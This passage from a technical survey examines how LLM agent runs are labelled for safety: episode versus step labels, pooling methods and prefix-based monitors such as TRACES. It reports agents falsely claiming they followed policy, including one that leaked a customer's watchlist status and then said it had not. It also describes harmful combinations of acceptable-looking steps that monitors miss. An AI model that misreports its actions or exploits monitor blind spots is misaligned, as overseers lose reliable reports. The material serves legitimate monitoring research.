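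A weak agent that fails before it reaches any sensitive data has taken no unsafe step, so the label "safe" is true but is poor evidence of how the agent would handle that data. In one run, an agent had to summarise a project's issues and redact sensitive details, but it read only titles and other metadata. The model judge called this an effective protective measure. The human reviewer marked the criterion "not applicable" because the agent had nothing to redact.

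Baek and colleagues exclude untested criteria from their safety scores and report how many there were. The highest share was 19.1%, or 67 of 350 criteria, for one agent on the Korean institute's own tasks. That agent met 227 of the remaining 283 criteria, or 80.2%. If the institute had counted the 67 untested criteria as passes, the agent's failure to do its work would have raised its score by almost four points, to 84%.

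### Acceptable steps that combine into harm

An agent may have good reason to read a private file and to post on a public page, but it causes harm when it posts what it read. *G-CARB* (2026) includes a test suite of 80 such leaks and 240 matched runs without a leak, in which the agent only posts, only reads, or does both without posting private data. Because the parts of each leak also occur in harmless runs, a monitor that is given single actions without their history has little evidence for identifying a leak.

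*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes business workflows that pass every individual check and still break policy. One of its four types is the cumulative-sum violation. In an invented example, an agent may approve refunds of up to $500 each and $2,000 a day in total. Five $450 refunds in one day are each within the $500 limit, but together they exceed the daily limit by $250. The same pattern appears in research agents. In *SciTrace* (2026), a tool monitor approved every call in some runs that GPT-4o judged unsafe as a whole.

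Whether these cases break the any-step rule depends on how step labels are defined. If annotators judge each refund alone, all five are safe but the episode is unsafe, so the rule fails. If they judge each refund given the prefix, as in TS-Bench, the fifth is unsafe because it takes the total over the limit, and the rule holds. Likewise, the public post is the unsafe step in the leak. The *StepSafe* guidelines also take this approach. Under them, annotators separately mark the earliest sign of preparation, the earliest unsafe action and the earliest irreversible harm, and later steps do not make harmless information-gathering unsafe.

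Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *TRACE* that a run can be unsafe even when its steps look harmless, because evidence of risk can be sparse, delayed or compositional. Only compositional evidence conflicts with the rule. A single unsafe step among a hundred, or one whose effects appear much later, is hard to find but still makes the maximum step label 1.

Judging steps by their prefix does not settle every case. An agent that opens 40 customer records when it needs three has clearly collected too much, but annotators could disagree about which record was the first excessive one. In such cases, the episode label can be more reliable than any choice of step.

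### Harm that the labeller cannot see

In one refund task in the Singapore–Korea evaluation, the agent noted in its reasoning that the customer's "critical" risk level and watchlist status had to stay internal. It then put both in its message to the customer, and afterwards reported that it had not revealed them. A labeller who relied on the agent's reasoning and closing report would think it had followed the policy, because the leak is visible only in the message.

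*HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark on following long company handbooks, found that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, often citing the sections it had violated. The paper calls the agent's self-report the least reliable part of the record. Quick verdicts are especially vulnerable to these false claims if the labeller reads the agent's summary first to save time.

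Evidence is mixed on whether model judges detect an agent's false claims about what it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that judges systematically fail to recognise runs in which the agent claims a success it did not achieve. By contrast, Baek and colleagues found that their judge generally caught false claims, for example when an email promised an attached handbook but the agent had attached nothing. Their judge had access to the tool calls and answered narrow factual questions, such as whether an email disclosed any API keys, which may explain the difference.

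Even the complete record of a run can be insufficient to label it correctly. If the address book has the wrong address for Anna Berg, no one reading the calendar run can tell, and expert step labels will be as wrong as the episode label. Only information from outside the run, such as a staff directory, can correct them.

| What happened | Effect on an outcome label | Effect on a verdict from a full reading |
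|---|---|---|
| Unsafe step, no harm | Misses the step | Catches it if the guidelines count attempts |
| Bad outcome, no unsafe step | Blames the agent wrongly if failure counts as unsafe | Usually right, unless the labeller judges the context |
| Acceptable steps, harmful combination | Right if the check covers the harm | Can be right, but step labels made in isolation will contradict it |
| Harm outside the labeller's view | Misses it unless the check covers it | Misses it if the record does not show it |

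### How far task success and safety diverge

The Singapore–Korea evaluation scored correctness and safety separately, so its results can be used to measure how poorly a "task done" label would work as a safety label. Each task had 5 to 15 yes/no criteria, which a model judge applied to the full run. Each institute built its own test environment and ran each agent ten times on each task. The counts in the table are totals across both institutes.

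| Agent | Scored runs | Fully correct | Fully correct and fully safe | Share of correct runs that were also safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 236 | 130 (55%) | 43 (18%) | 33% |
| Model B | 235 | 137 (58%) | 95 (40%) | 69% |
| Model C | 232 | 120 (52%) | 51 (22%) | 43% |

Of the 387 fully correct runs, 198 (51%) were not fully safe. The error from treating correct runs as safe also varies by agent, so a constant correction would not fix it. The three agents completed tasks at similar rates, but Model B was about twice as likely as the others to complete them safely. Model A had a higher completion rate than Model C but a lower safe completion rate.

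A run is fully safe only if it meets every safety criterion. The agents met at least 80% of the individual criteria in every group of tasks. They still consistently fell short of full safety on some tasks. In one, a pushy customer asked about a delayed laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C handled the delivery query correctly all 20 times, but none of those runs was fully safe.

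Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2026), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, found a similar gap for agents that operate web applications. Their 375 tasks carry 3,057 policy constraints, such as asking the user before deleting a record. They compare the completion rate with *completion under policy*, which counts a task only if the agent finishes it and violates no policy. Averaged over three agents, completion was 24.3% and completion under policy 15.0%, so about 38% of completed tasks involved a violation. (The agents had three attempts at each task and needed one to qualify, so these are shares of tasks, not of runs.)

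| Agent | Completion | Completion under policy | Share of completions without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | 33.8% | 20.0% | 59% |
| WorkArena-Legacy | 26.0% | 15.0% | 58% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | 80% |

WebVoyager seldom reached states where the policies applied, so Levy and colleagues attribute its small gap to weakness, even though the gap makes it appear the most careful of the three agents. They also found that completion under policy fell from 18.2% for tasks with one active policy to 7.1% for tasks with five or more, while plain completion hardly changed. This fits the any-step rule, since each added constraint is another chance for a violation. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages do not describe current agents, although the Singapore–Korea results suggest that the gap has persisted.

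### Checking after every action

A developer who controls the environment can make the any-step rule true by design. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in another paper called *Beyond Task Completion*, train agents that operate a desktop computer. They take an ordinary task, add a hazard that the agent can avoid, and write a detector for it. If H is the set of forbidden combinations of state s and action a, the safety score of a run is

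r = ∏ₜ 1[(sₜ, aₜ) ∉ H]

Each factor is 1 if the step avoids the hazard and 0 if it triggers the hazard, so a single trigger makes the product 0. The unsafe label Y = 1 − r therefore equals the maximum of the step labels.

For a fake pop-up, the detector checks whether the agent clicked inside the dialog box. For an imitation website, it checks the address of the active page and forbids clicks and typing in the page itself, but allows the agent to enter the official address. Kang and colleagues run the check after every action because an agent may trigger the hazard and then restore the files, leaving the computer in the same final state as a careful agent would.

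This design catches unsafe steps that cause no lasting harm, but only if the developers listed the hazard. An agent that ignores the pop-up and deletes an unrelated folder still gets r = 1. A detector that examines one state and one action can also miss a leak spread over two steps, unless the state records what the agent has already read.

An agent that does nothing also gets r = 1, so Kang and colleagues multiply the safety score by a score for completing the task. Their results on OS-BLIND, an existing safety benchmark, don't include that second factor. They report the share of attacks that did not succeed, and they note that this measure does not distinguish safe continuation from refusal or failure. Their main supervised model avoided 66.3% of attacks. Replacing the training examples of safe continuation with more refusals barely changed that figure, to 66.7%, but reduced the model's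 success on ordinary desktop tasks from 49.7% to 43.2%.

### What length does to the label

Even when the any-step rule holds perfectly, an "unsafe" label becomes less informative about individual steps as episodes get longer. Suppose each step is unsafe with probability p, independently of the others. An episode of T steps is safe only if all its steps are, which has probability (1 − p)^T, so it is unsafe with probability 1 − (1 − p)^T. An unsafe step always makes its episode unsafe. The probability that a given step is unsafe, given that its episode is, is therefore

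p / (1 − (1 − p)^T)

| Steps in the episode (p = 0.02) | Unsafe episodes | Unsafe steps within an unsafe episode |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.6% | 20.8% |
| 24 | 38.4% | 5.2% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 2.3% |

In a 100-step episode, learning that the episode is unsafe raises the probability that any one step is unsafe only from 2% to 2.3%. The label is still correct about the episode, but it provides almost no information about individual steps. A "safe" label still means that all 100 steps are safe, but only 13.3% of episodes receive it.

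The multiple-instance literature calls the quantity in the last column the *witness rate*. According to *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, a very high witness rate turns the problem into ordinary supervised learning with one-sided label noise. A low rate makes positive and negative bags look alike, and pooling then dilutes the few positive instances. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* (2011) recounts an earlier result that, when instances are independent, learning from bags is as easy as learning from single instances with one-sided label noise. The paper then considers bags whose instances may depend on one another.

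In a set of 1,000 episodes of 24 steps each, about 384 episodes are unsafe. Copying their label onto every step marks about 9,200 steps as unsafe, but only about 480 of them are. The labels copied from safe episodes are all correct.

Episode length also affects comparisons between systems. Two agents with the same 2% rate per step would have unsafe-episode rates of 9.6% and 86.7% if one worked on 5-step tasks and the other on 100-step tasks. Rates per step can instead understate harm in long episodes, because one serious leak in 100 steps is a rate of only 1%. In *G-CARB*, a control method that limited the rate of harmful steps stayed within its budget while the average harm per episode exceeded it.

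Labelling errors accumulate in the same way. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of safe steps at random, it will flag 63% of safe 100-step runs. The effect was mild in the Singapore–Korea evaluation. In a sample of Singapore's runs, the model judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.3% of criteria but only 91.7% of whole runs.

### When unsafe steps cluster

The steps in a real episode are not independent. An agent that has misunderstood a privacy rule may break it repeatedly, and one that notices a mistake may become more careful. *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class* calls independence a very limiting assumption.

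When episodes are of equal length, the share of steps that are unsafe within unsafe episodes equals the overall share of unsafe steps divided by the share of unsafe episodes. Clustering puts the same number of unsafe steps into fewer episodes, which makes the episode label more informative. For example, if 100-step episodes average two unsafe steps each, and those steps come in bursts of five that occur at random, about 33% of episodes are unsafe, and 6.1% of the steps in those episodes are unsafe. If the unsafe steps occurred independently, the second figure would be 2.3%. In the extreme case, 2% of episodes are unsafe from start to finish, and copying the label onto every step produces no errors.

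The share can also be lower than the formula predicts. If every unsafe run contains exactly one unsafe step, for example because someone halts the agent right after it, the share is 1/T, the lowest value the any-step rule allows. At 100 steps, that is 1%. A project can estimate its own share by having an expert label every step in a few dozen unsafe runs. In the pilot by Qi and colleagues, 28% of the steps in failed runs were errors, but most errors are not safety violations, so the share of unsafe steps may be much lower.

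### Labelling segments

Short episodes have more informative labels, so annotators can split a long run into segments and label each one. If steps are unsafe independently of one another, splitting a 100-step run into 20 five-step segments raises the average share of steps that are unsafe under an "unsafe" label from 2.3% to 20.8%. Labelling the segments takes 20 judgements. On average about two segments will be unsafe, and labelling their individual steps takes about ten more, so the annotator can label every step with about 30 judgements instead of 100. The time saved is proportionally smaller because someone still has to read all 100 steps.

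The accuracy and cost of labels also depend on where segments begin and end. Martinsson, Mogren and colleagues (2025), in *The Accuracy Cost of Weakness*, analysed fixed-length segments for events such as birdsong in a recording, where the annotator marks a segment if it covers enough of the event. They compared this with an ideal method that places the boundaries where each event begins and ends. The ideal method was more accurate and had a lower annotation cost in most realistic scenarios, which supports adapting segments to the content.

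Fixed cuts can also separate the parts of a harmful combination in an agent run. If a cut falls after step 4 of the calendar run, an annotator who is shown only steps 5 to 8 sees an email with notes attached, but not the earlier observation that the notes discuss salaries. Cutting where the agent moves from one subtask to the next would help, as would showing the annotator all earlier steps along with the segment. The evidence from birdsong does not settle how well either works for agents, because an unsafe plan may not have a visible start and end the way a bird call does in a recording.

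### When an episode label is valid

Counting unsafe episodes requires a label based on the agent's actions instead of its success, a record that shows the harm, and a separate category for runs that never reached the risk. It does not require the any-step rule. Comparing two systems also requires tasks of similar length, or at least results broken down by length.

Whether safe episodes can supply safe steps depends on the labeling rule. A careful verdict is adequate if the guidelines count failed attempts, and a per-action detector is adequate for the hazards on its list. An outcome label is inadequate because a run can succeed even if some of its steps are unsafe. *PolicyGuide* reports that nearly half of the state-changing calls in a standard agent's successful retail runs lacked a required check.

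Drawing unsafe steps from unsafe episodes is more demanding. Annotators must judge each action in light of the steps before it, and the witness rate (the share of steps in an unsafe episode that are unsafe) must be high enough for the intended use. If each step independently has a 0.02 probability of being unsafe, copying the episode label is right for about one step in five in unsafe 5-step episodes, but only one in 43 in unsafe 100-step episodes. Long episodes therefore need either segment labels or a learning method that does better than copying.

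An episode label is sufficient for localisation only if whatever produced it also recorded the step it was based on. A per-action detector can do this with no extra work by saving the step at which it fired, and a human reader can note the step that decided the verdict.

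## How step scores are learned from episode labels

Each method in this section produces a *step scorer*, a model that gives each step a risk score, from episodes with little or no information about individual steps. Most of the methods learn from episode labels, so they need a formula that connects the step scores to the episode's label. The formula largely determines which mistakes the scorer makes.

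A scorer usually outputs a *logit*, which can be any real number. The function σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) converts a logit s into a probability, so a logit of −2 means 12%, 0 means 50% and 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For an episode with label Y (1 for unsafe) and predicted probability P of being unsafe, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Y log P − (1 − Y) log(1 − P). It is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one.

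### Copying the label to every step

The simplest method gives every step its episode's label and trains an ordinary classifier on the labeled steps. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) works out what such a classifier learns. Constrained reinforcement learning trains agents to earn a reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. In the paper, an evaluator watches a simulated robot or car and marks a segment of its run unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

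If pₜ is the estimated probability that state t is safe, the segment is safe with probability ∏ pₜ and unsafe with probability 1 − ∏ pₜ. Over a long segment, the product shrinks towards zero, which makes training unstable. Chirra and colleagues therefore replace 1 − ∏ pₜ with ∏ (1 − pₜ), the probability that *every* state in the segment is unsafe. Training with this replacement is the same as giving each state the segment's label.

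They then prove what the best possible scorer would output. If a state occurs with frequency d_safe in safe segments and d_unsafe in unsafe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is

p* = d_safe / (d_safe + d_unsafe)

Suppose agents open a user's private notes in 40 safe runs and 100 unsafe ones, and doing so is always harmless. The scorer gives this action a 40/140 = 29% chance of being safe and flags it as unsafe. If the labels are correct, the scorer's only errors are false flags like this one. An unsafe step never occurs in a safe run, so its p* is 0 and the scorer always flags it. Chirra and colleagues note that only segments of length one are guaranteed to eliminate false flags.

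Long episodes make the problem worse. In the earlier example, each step is unsafe with probability 0.02. In 24-step runs, 37% of all harmless steps come from unsafe runs, so a harmless step of a common kind gets a risk score of 37%. In 100-step runs, the same step gets 86%, and a threshold of 50% would flag nearly everything. Unsafe steps still rank above harmless ones because they score 100%. A developer could use a few step labels to choose a better threshold, but episode labels alone give little guidance on where to put it.

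In practice the method can still work well. Chirra and colleagues used labels for whole episodes in seven simulated environments. In one of them, Walker2d, their agent earned an average reward of 2,783, against 2,947 for the best run of an agent that knew the true safety cost. In another, Car Circle, it earned 9.4 against 14.3, and allowing it a little more estimated cost improved its performance, as one would expect if the scorer was flagging harmless states. In their driving tasks, an untrained agent was so unsafe that every long segment would have received the label "unsafe", which leaves nothing to learn from. There they had to label single states. (A script that knew the true cost supplied all the labels, so these results don't include human error.)

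Copying the episode label to every step is also doubtful when the user's task is itself an attack. *Agent MechSuits* (2026) argues that labelling every step of a malicious run harmful confuses the intent of the task with the harm done by an action, and makes a detector less useful for deciding when to intervene. Its step labels mark only the actions that carry out the attack, and the paper tests separately whether the detector can anticipate those actions.

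### Scoring steps and pooling the scores

*Multiple-instance learning* trains a model without labeling every step in an unsafe run as unsafe. The model scores each step, a pooling formula combines the scores into one episode score, and the loss compares only that score with the episode label. If one unsafe step makes the whole episode unsafe, the natural formula is the maximum, which *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection* (2018) uses as its starting point for detecting sounds in recordings.

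Suppose a half-trained scorer gives the eight steps of the calendar run the logits −4, −4, −1, −2, 3, −3, −3 and −1. Only step 5, the email that leaks the notes, has a positive logit. Suppose also that a strict annotator would count step 3, opening the notes, as unsafe, so its logit of −1 is too low. The episode label is "unsafe". The table shows the episode probability that each formula produces and how much of the resulting correction applies to step 3.

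| Pooling | How it combines the steps | Episode probability | Share of the correction that reaches step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Highest logit | 95% | 0 |
| Top-3 | Average of the three highest logits | 58% | 33% |
| Log-sum-exp, λ = 6 | (1/λ) log Σ exp(λ · logit) | 95% | practically 0 |
| Log-sum-exp, λ = 1 | as above | 95% | 1.7% |
| Noisy-or | 1 − ∏ (1 − probability) | 98% | 15% |
| Mean | Average logit | 13% | 12.5% |

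With the maximum, step 5 alone gives the episode a score of 95%. The loss is therefore close to zero, and raising the score of step 3 would not reduce it. Log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum, and with λ = 6 it behaves almost identically here. Once one step stands out, training does little to change the scores of the others. The scorer can still learn that opening private notes is unsafe if other runs contain that act and nothing worse, but it may not learn that an act is unsafe if a more obviously unsafe one always accompanies it.

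The other formulas have the opposite problem. Top-3 pooling corrects step 3, but it gives the same correction to step 8, the final report, which is labelled safe in the table of step labels. In effect, it treats every unsafe run as having three unsafe steps. The mean raises the scores of all eight steps. *Weakly Supervised Medical Diagnosis and Localization from Multiple Resolutions* (2018) describes the same trade-off in medical images, where maximum pooling tends to underestimate the size of an object and average pooling tends to overestimate it.

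*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), which scores reasoning steps, averages the step probabilities pₜ with weights proportional to exp(pₜ/α), so that riskier steps count more. The result approaches the maximum step probability as α shrinks and the plain average as α grows. With α = 0.2, the calendar run gets an episode probability of 87%, and step 5 has 89% of the weight.

How much the maximum neglects other steps also depends on the scorer. *Comparing the Max and Noisy-Or Pooling Functions in Multiple Instance Learning* (2018) points out that in a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, a correction applied at one step also spreads to its neighbours. This helps if the neighbours share the fault, but in the calendar run it might also raise the score of the harmless contact search at step 4.

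The pooled logit also depends on the number of steps. If n steps all have the same logit s, log-sum-exp gives s + (log n)/λ. With λ = 6 and every step at −2, the pooled logit is −1.73 for 5 steps and −1.23 for 100, so the probability that the episode is unsafe rises from 15% to 23% even though the step logits are identical. A 20% threshold would flag only the longer episode.

*Revisiting Multiple Instance Neural Networks* (2016) gives a version that divides the sum by n before taking the logarithm, which removes this effect when all scores are equal. *AGE-MIL* (2026), which predicts a patient's risk from several tissue slides, uses the same correction with λ = 1. However, the correction can hide a single bad step in a long run:

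| Pooling | 5 steps, all at −2 | 100 steps, all at −2 | 5 steps, one at 4 and the rest at −2 | 100 steps, one at 4 and the rest at −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 12% | 12% | 98% | 98% |
| Top-3 | 12% | 12% | 50% | 50% |
| Log-sum-exp, λ = 6 | 15% | 23% | 98% | 98% |
| The same, divided by n | 12% | 12% | 98% | 96% |
| Log-sum-exp, λ = 1, divided by n | 12% | 12% | 92% | 40% |
| Noisy-or | 47% | over 99.9% | 99% | over 99.9% |

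Noisy-or gives longer runs higher scores. These scores are exactly right if steps are unsafe independently and the step probabilities are accurate, since a hundred steps with a 12% risk each almost guarantee at least one unsafe step. But if 12% only reflects the scorer's general uncertainty about ordinary steps, the length effect is a mistake, and noisy-or flags every long run.

### Learning a cost from undesirable runs

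Sometimes a developer has a few runs that people reported as bad and a large pile that nobody has labelled. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, learn a cost between 0 and 1 for each step from such data. They draw a "bag" of K undesirable runs and a bag of K unlabelled runs, and compute each bag's average total cost:

S = (1/K) Σ_runs Σₜ γᵗ cₜ

Here cₜ is the cost of step t, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. The loss is −log[exp(S_bad) / (exp(S_bad) + exp(S_unlabelled))], which falls as the undesirable bag's cost rises relative to the unlabelled bag's.

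The comparison makes sense only if the unlabelled bag contains some good runs. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is good, a bag of K runs contains at least one good run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 10%, this probability is 57% for bags of 8 runs and 97% for bags of 32. Burnwal and colleagues also assume that undesirable runs have similar total costs.

The method is a form of multiple-instance learning, but its bags hold whole runs instead of steps, and it sums costs over steps rather than taking the maximum. Apart from the small effect of γ, a cost of 0.8 on the leaking email therefore fits one bad run as well as a cost of 0.1 on each of its eight steps. Distinguishing the two requires comparing many runs, and the method will still assign some cost to any harmless action that is more common in bad runs.

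Step costs learned this way may be good enough for training an agent. Burnwal and colleagues use them to give risky runs less weight when a new agent learns by imitation, and report a median safety performance 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method. An agent can avoid bad runs even if the costs are assigned to the wrong steps within them. But a person who wants to know which step to fix needs to check the costs before using them.

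### Learning from successful runs only

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu et al., 2026) introduces OAT, a method trained only on successful runs. OAT takes a language model's internal activations at each step of a run and learns to reconstruct how they normally change over time. Given a failed run, it scores each step by the squared distance between the actual activations and the reconstruction. It then flags either the three highest-scoring steps or every step that scores above a threshold.

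One study collected 103 successful runs of a tool-using agent, trained on 80% of them, and tested on 88 failed runs in which people had marked the steps that contributed to the failure.

| Method | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One step chosen at random | 0.255 | 0.529 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.181 | 0.515 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.411 | 0.589 |
| OAT, three highest steps | 0.420 | 0.629 |
| OAT, threshold | 0.435 | 0.629 |

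AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance. OAT scores far higher than GPT-5, but GPT-5 is a weak baseline because it did worse than random choice here. Isolation Forest, an old and simple method for spotting unusual data points, scores each step separately and comes within 2.4 points of OAT's best F1. Most of the gain over prompting therefore comes from learning what normal steps look like, and only a little comes from OAT's more complex model of how steps follow one another.

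OAT looks for causes of task failure, so it is difficult to apply to safety, where an unsafe run can still complete its task. The script that checked the calendar run returned "task done", so the leaking email would enter the training data as an example of normal behaviour. Successful runs in *PolicyGuide* often skipped required checks, and a model trained on runs like these would learn to treat skipping a check as normal. Training on runs that a careful reader judged safe would avoid this, although harmless but unusual steps would still score high.

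The threshold is also too loose for live monitoring. Yeh and colleagues set it so that it flags about 20% of the steps in successful runs. If each step's chance of being flagged were independent, about 89% of successful ten-step runs would contain at least one flagged step. The threshold may be acceptable for someone who already knows that a run failed and wants a shortlist of steps to read.

### Letting risk rise over a prefix

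A monitor that works during a run needs a risk score for each prefix, and the score should be able to start low and rise. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) gives each step a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the factors so far to predict the probability that the run is still free of violations. Since no factor exceeds 1, the predicted risk can never fall, which suits violations that later steps can't undo.

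For the calendar run, the factors might be 0.99, 0.99, 0.90, 0.98, 0.10, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95. The predicted risk is then 14% after step 4, 91% after step 5 and 92% at the end. The loss is the cross-entropy between the final product and the episode label.

This is the product that Chirra and colleagues abandoned because it collapses over long segments. Low and colleagues keep it stable by adding the factors' logarithms and limiting each logarithm to a minimum of −7. They also let each factor depend on a running summary of earlier steps, so the same action can be harmless in one run and a violation in another.

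One label per run doesn't determine which step's factor is low, because swapping the factors for steps 3 and 5 would leave the product unchanged. The model has to learn this by comparing runs. A step that is also common in acceptable runs will tend to keep a factor near 1. Labels on intermediate prefixes directly narrow down where the first violation occurred. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable up to step 40, the first violation lies between steps 21 and 40.

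Low and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, where a run counts as a violation once its accumulated cost exceeds 25. In the main comparison, their agents stayed below that limit on average in all eight tasks, using about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task. A simpler method with the same information used 6,000 or 12,000 labelled runs per task and exceeded the limit in five of the eight tasks. The simulator records the true cost of every step, so they could also check the timing of the learned costs, which typically peak near the step where the run crosses the limit. They describe the learned costs as substitutes that are useful for control, not as a recovery of the true costs.

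### TRACES

*TRACES* (Li, Li et al., 2026) applies prefix losses to language-model agents. It is a separate method from TraCeS. A second language model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, reads the agent's run, and TRACES takes that model's internal activations at each action. TRACES first learns, without safety labels, to describe the activations in terms of eight recurring patterns. A small recurrent network then reads the activations and patterns in order. After each step t, it outputs a logit ℓₜ that estimates how likely the whole run is to turn out unsafe.

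The training loss has three parts, with weights of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.05:

- *Final loss*: the cross-entropy between the last logit and the episode label.
- *Prefix loss*: in safe runs, every prefix has the target "safe". In unsafe runs, every prefix has the target "unsafe", but a prefix of t steps out of T counts with weight wₜ = ((t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ))^γ, or zero if t/T is below ρ.
- *Ranking loss*: in unsafe runs, max(0, m − ℓ_late + ℓ_early), which penalises the model unless a later prefix scores higher than an earlier one by at least the margin m.

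With ρ = 0.25 and γ = 1 (values chosen here for illustration), the eight prefixes of the calendar run get weights of 0, 0, 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 and 1. The last three, which come after the leak, account for 71% of the total. The weights depend only on each prefix's position in the run, so they would be the same if the leak happened at step 1. DreamGuard's graded targets, by contrast, rise towards a hazard step that an annotator has identified.

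Li and colleagues trained on 600 of ATBench's 1,000 runs, chose settings on another 200 and tested on the remaining 200. Besides F1 on complete runs, they report two measures of early warning. The *early-detection rate* is the share of unsafe runs that the monitor flags before the last step. *EAUPC* is the average of the AUROCs for separating safe from unsafe runs after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their steps, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The ablation, which changes one or more parts of the method at a time, also reports *early-alert precision*. The paper doesn't define this formally, but the figures are consistent with it being the share of early-flagged runs that are labeled "unsafe".

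| Variant (Llama-3.1-8B, ATBench) | F1 | Early-detection rate | Early-alert precision | EAUPC | Safe runs flagged early, of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode label copied to every prefix | 83.0 | 86.9 | 56.6 | 74.2 | 66 |
| Top-k pooling, no recurrent network | 72.6 | 23.2 | 95.8 | 76.1 | 1 |
| Without prefix loss | 80.9 | 33.3 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 13 |
| Without ranking loss | 83.7 | 40.4 | 70.2 | 74.3 | 17 |
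| Full method | 86.3 | 41.4 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 13 |

The last column follows from the other figures, which all fit a test set of 99 unsafe and 101 safe runs. Li and colleagues conclude that copying labels detects risk early only by raising too many alarms. It does raise too many on ATBench, where it flags 66 of the 101 safe runs before they end.

However, much of that difference may come from the alarm threshold. On EAUPC, copying is 3.7 points behind the full method and top-k pooling is 1.8 behind. An AUROC near 78% on 200 runs has a standard error of about three points, though the differences between variants are somewhat more reliable than that because all were tested on the same runs. A higher threshold for the copied-label monitor would have reduced both its detections and its false alarms. The table therefore compares monitors that differ greatly in how readily they raise an alarm, and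 is less informative about how well each separates safe runs from unsafe ones.

The low F1 of top-k pooling is also hard to attribute to pooling, because that variant lacks the recurrent network and so cannot follow how a run develops. A fairer test would keep the network and change only the loss. The full method often flags unsafe runs late. It flags 91 of the 99 by the end but only 41 before the last step, so it flags at least 50 only at the final action.

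Li and colleagues repeated the ablation on the safety part of ASSEBench. Copying was again clearly worse than the full method, with an EAUPC 13 points lower, but this time because it flagged fewer unsafe runs early (27.1% against 39.2%), not because it raised too many alarms. Its precision was nearly the same (78.0% against 77.5%).

The ASSEBench figures should be read with some caution because they imply inconsistent shares of unsafe runs. The unsafe share of a test set can be calculated from accuracy, recall and F1 as (1 − accuracy) / (2 × recall × (1/F1 − 1)). This gives about 70% for the full method, 60% for copying and 43% for the variant without the ranking loss, so these rows cannot describe the same test runs unless some of the numbers are wrong. In the main comparison on this dataset, the share is 55% for AgentDoG, a competing monitor, when built on Qwen3-4B. A monitor that flags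 everything has an F1 of 71% when 55% of runs are unsafe and 82% when 70% are, so the higher F1 of TRACES in that comparison, 87.5 against 83.8 for AgentDoG, may not show that TRACES is the better monitor. The ATBench rows do not have this problem.

### What the early warnings measure

On ATBench, TRACES with Llama-3.1-8B has an EAUPC of 77.9%, compared with 62.9% for the best competing method. Part of this lead comes from differences in how the methods were trained and prompted. Of the competing methods, only AgentDoG was fine-tuned on the benchmark's episode labels, and it learned to judge complete runs, whereas TRACES also trained on prefixes. General-purpose models such as GPT-5.2 were prompted to judge only the prefix they were given and not to assume future unsafe behaviour without evidence.

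That prompt asks whether anything unsafe has happened or is emerging, but the metric rewards predicting the label of the whole run. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent enriches sales leads, uses access tokens and reads account messages, then creates a $129.99 checkout at step 10 without asking the user. If the checkout is the only unsafe step, a judge that marks the first nine steps safe is correct, but it is still counted as missing the early warning. TRACES flagged the run at step 6, when the agent logged personal details in a customer database. That step may have been a real warning sign, or even a violation itself, but the episode label isn't enough to tell which.

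More generally, a monitor can score well on these metrics by recognising risky *situations* rather than unsafe acts. Suppose a monitor sets its score from the user's request and never changes it. If some kinds of request lead to unsafe runs more often than others, the monitor will have a good EAUPC, and every alarm on an unsafe run longer than one step will count as early detection. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*, where a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. All methods that learn from episode labels are vulnerable to it, because their losses don't distinguish unsafe acts from the situations where they usually occur.

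Several findings suggest that TRACES relies partly on such surroundings. Li and colleagues looked at the steps that most strongly activated each of the eight learned patterns. For the pattern most associated with danger, 96.7% of these steps came from unsafe runs. In these steps, a tool had returned an irrelevant web page and the agent had carried on. The irrelevant page comes from the simulated tool, although carrying on with bad data can be a failure by the agent. If such pages are more common in ATBench's unsafe runs, a model could do well by recognising the page and ignoring the agent's response.

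The false alarms fit the same explanation. In one safe run, the agent checks an invoice, confirms that the payee is verified and then sends a reminder. The risk score jumps at the confirmation, even though that step makes the reminder safe. Li and colleagues suggest that the combination of payments and access tokens caused the jump. In another safe run, the user asks for a test with made-up customer data, and the score is high from the first step, probably because of API keys and database updates.

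The missed runs lack those cues. In one, a user tells the agent to ignore credit limits and run a long series of paid searches, and the agent also generates 10,000 synthetic profiles. Every call looks valid, the harm lies in the total cost, and the score stays low throughout. In another, the agent reads an equipment identifier from a video thumbnail and uses it, without checking it, to change a heating system's configuration. The score rises only when the agent makes the change.

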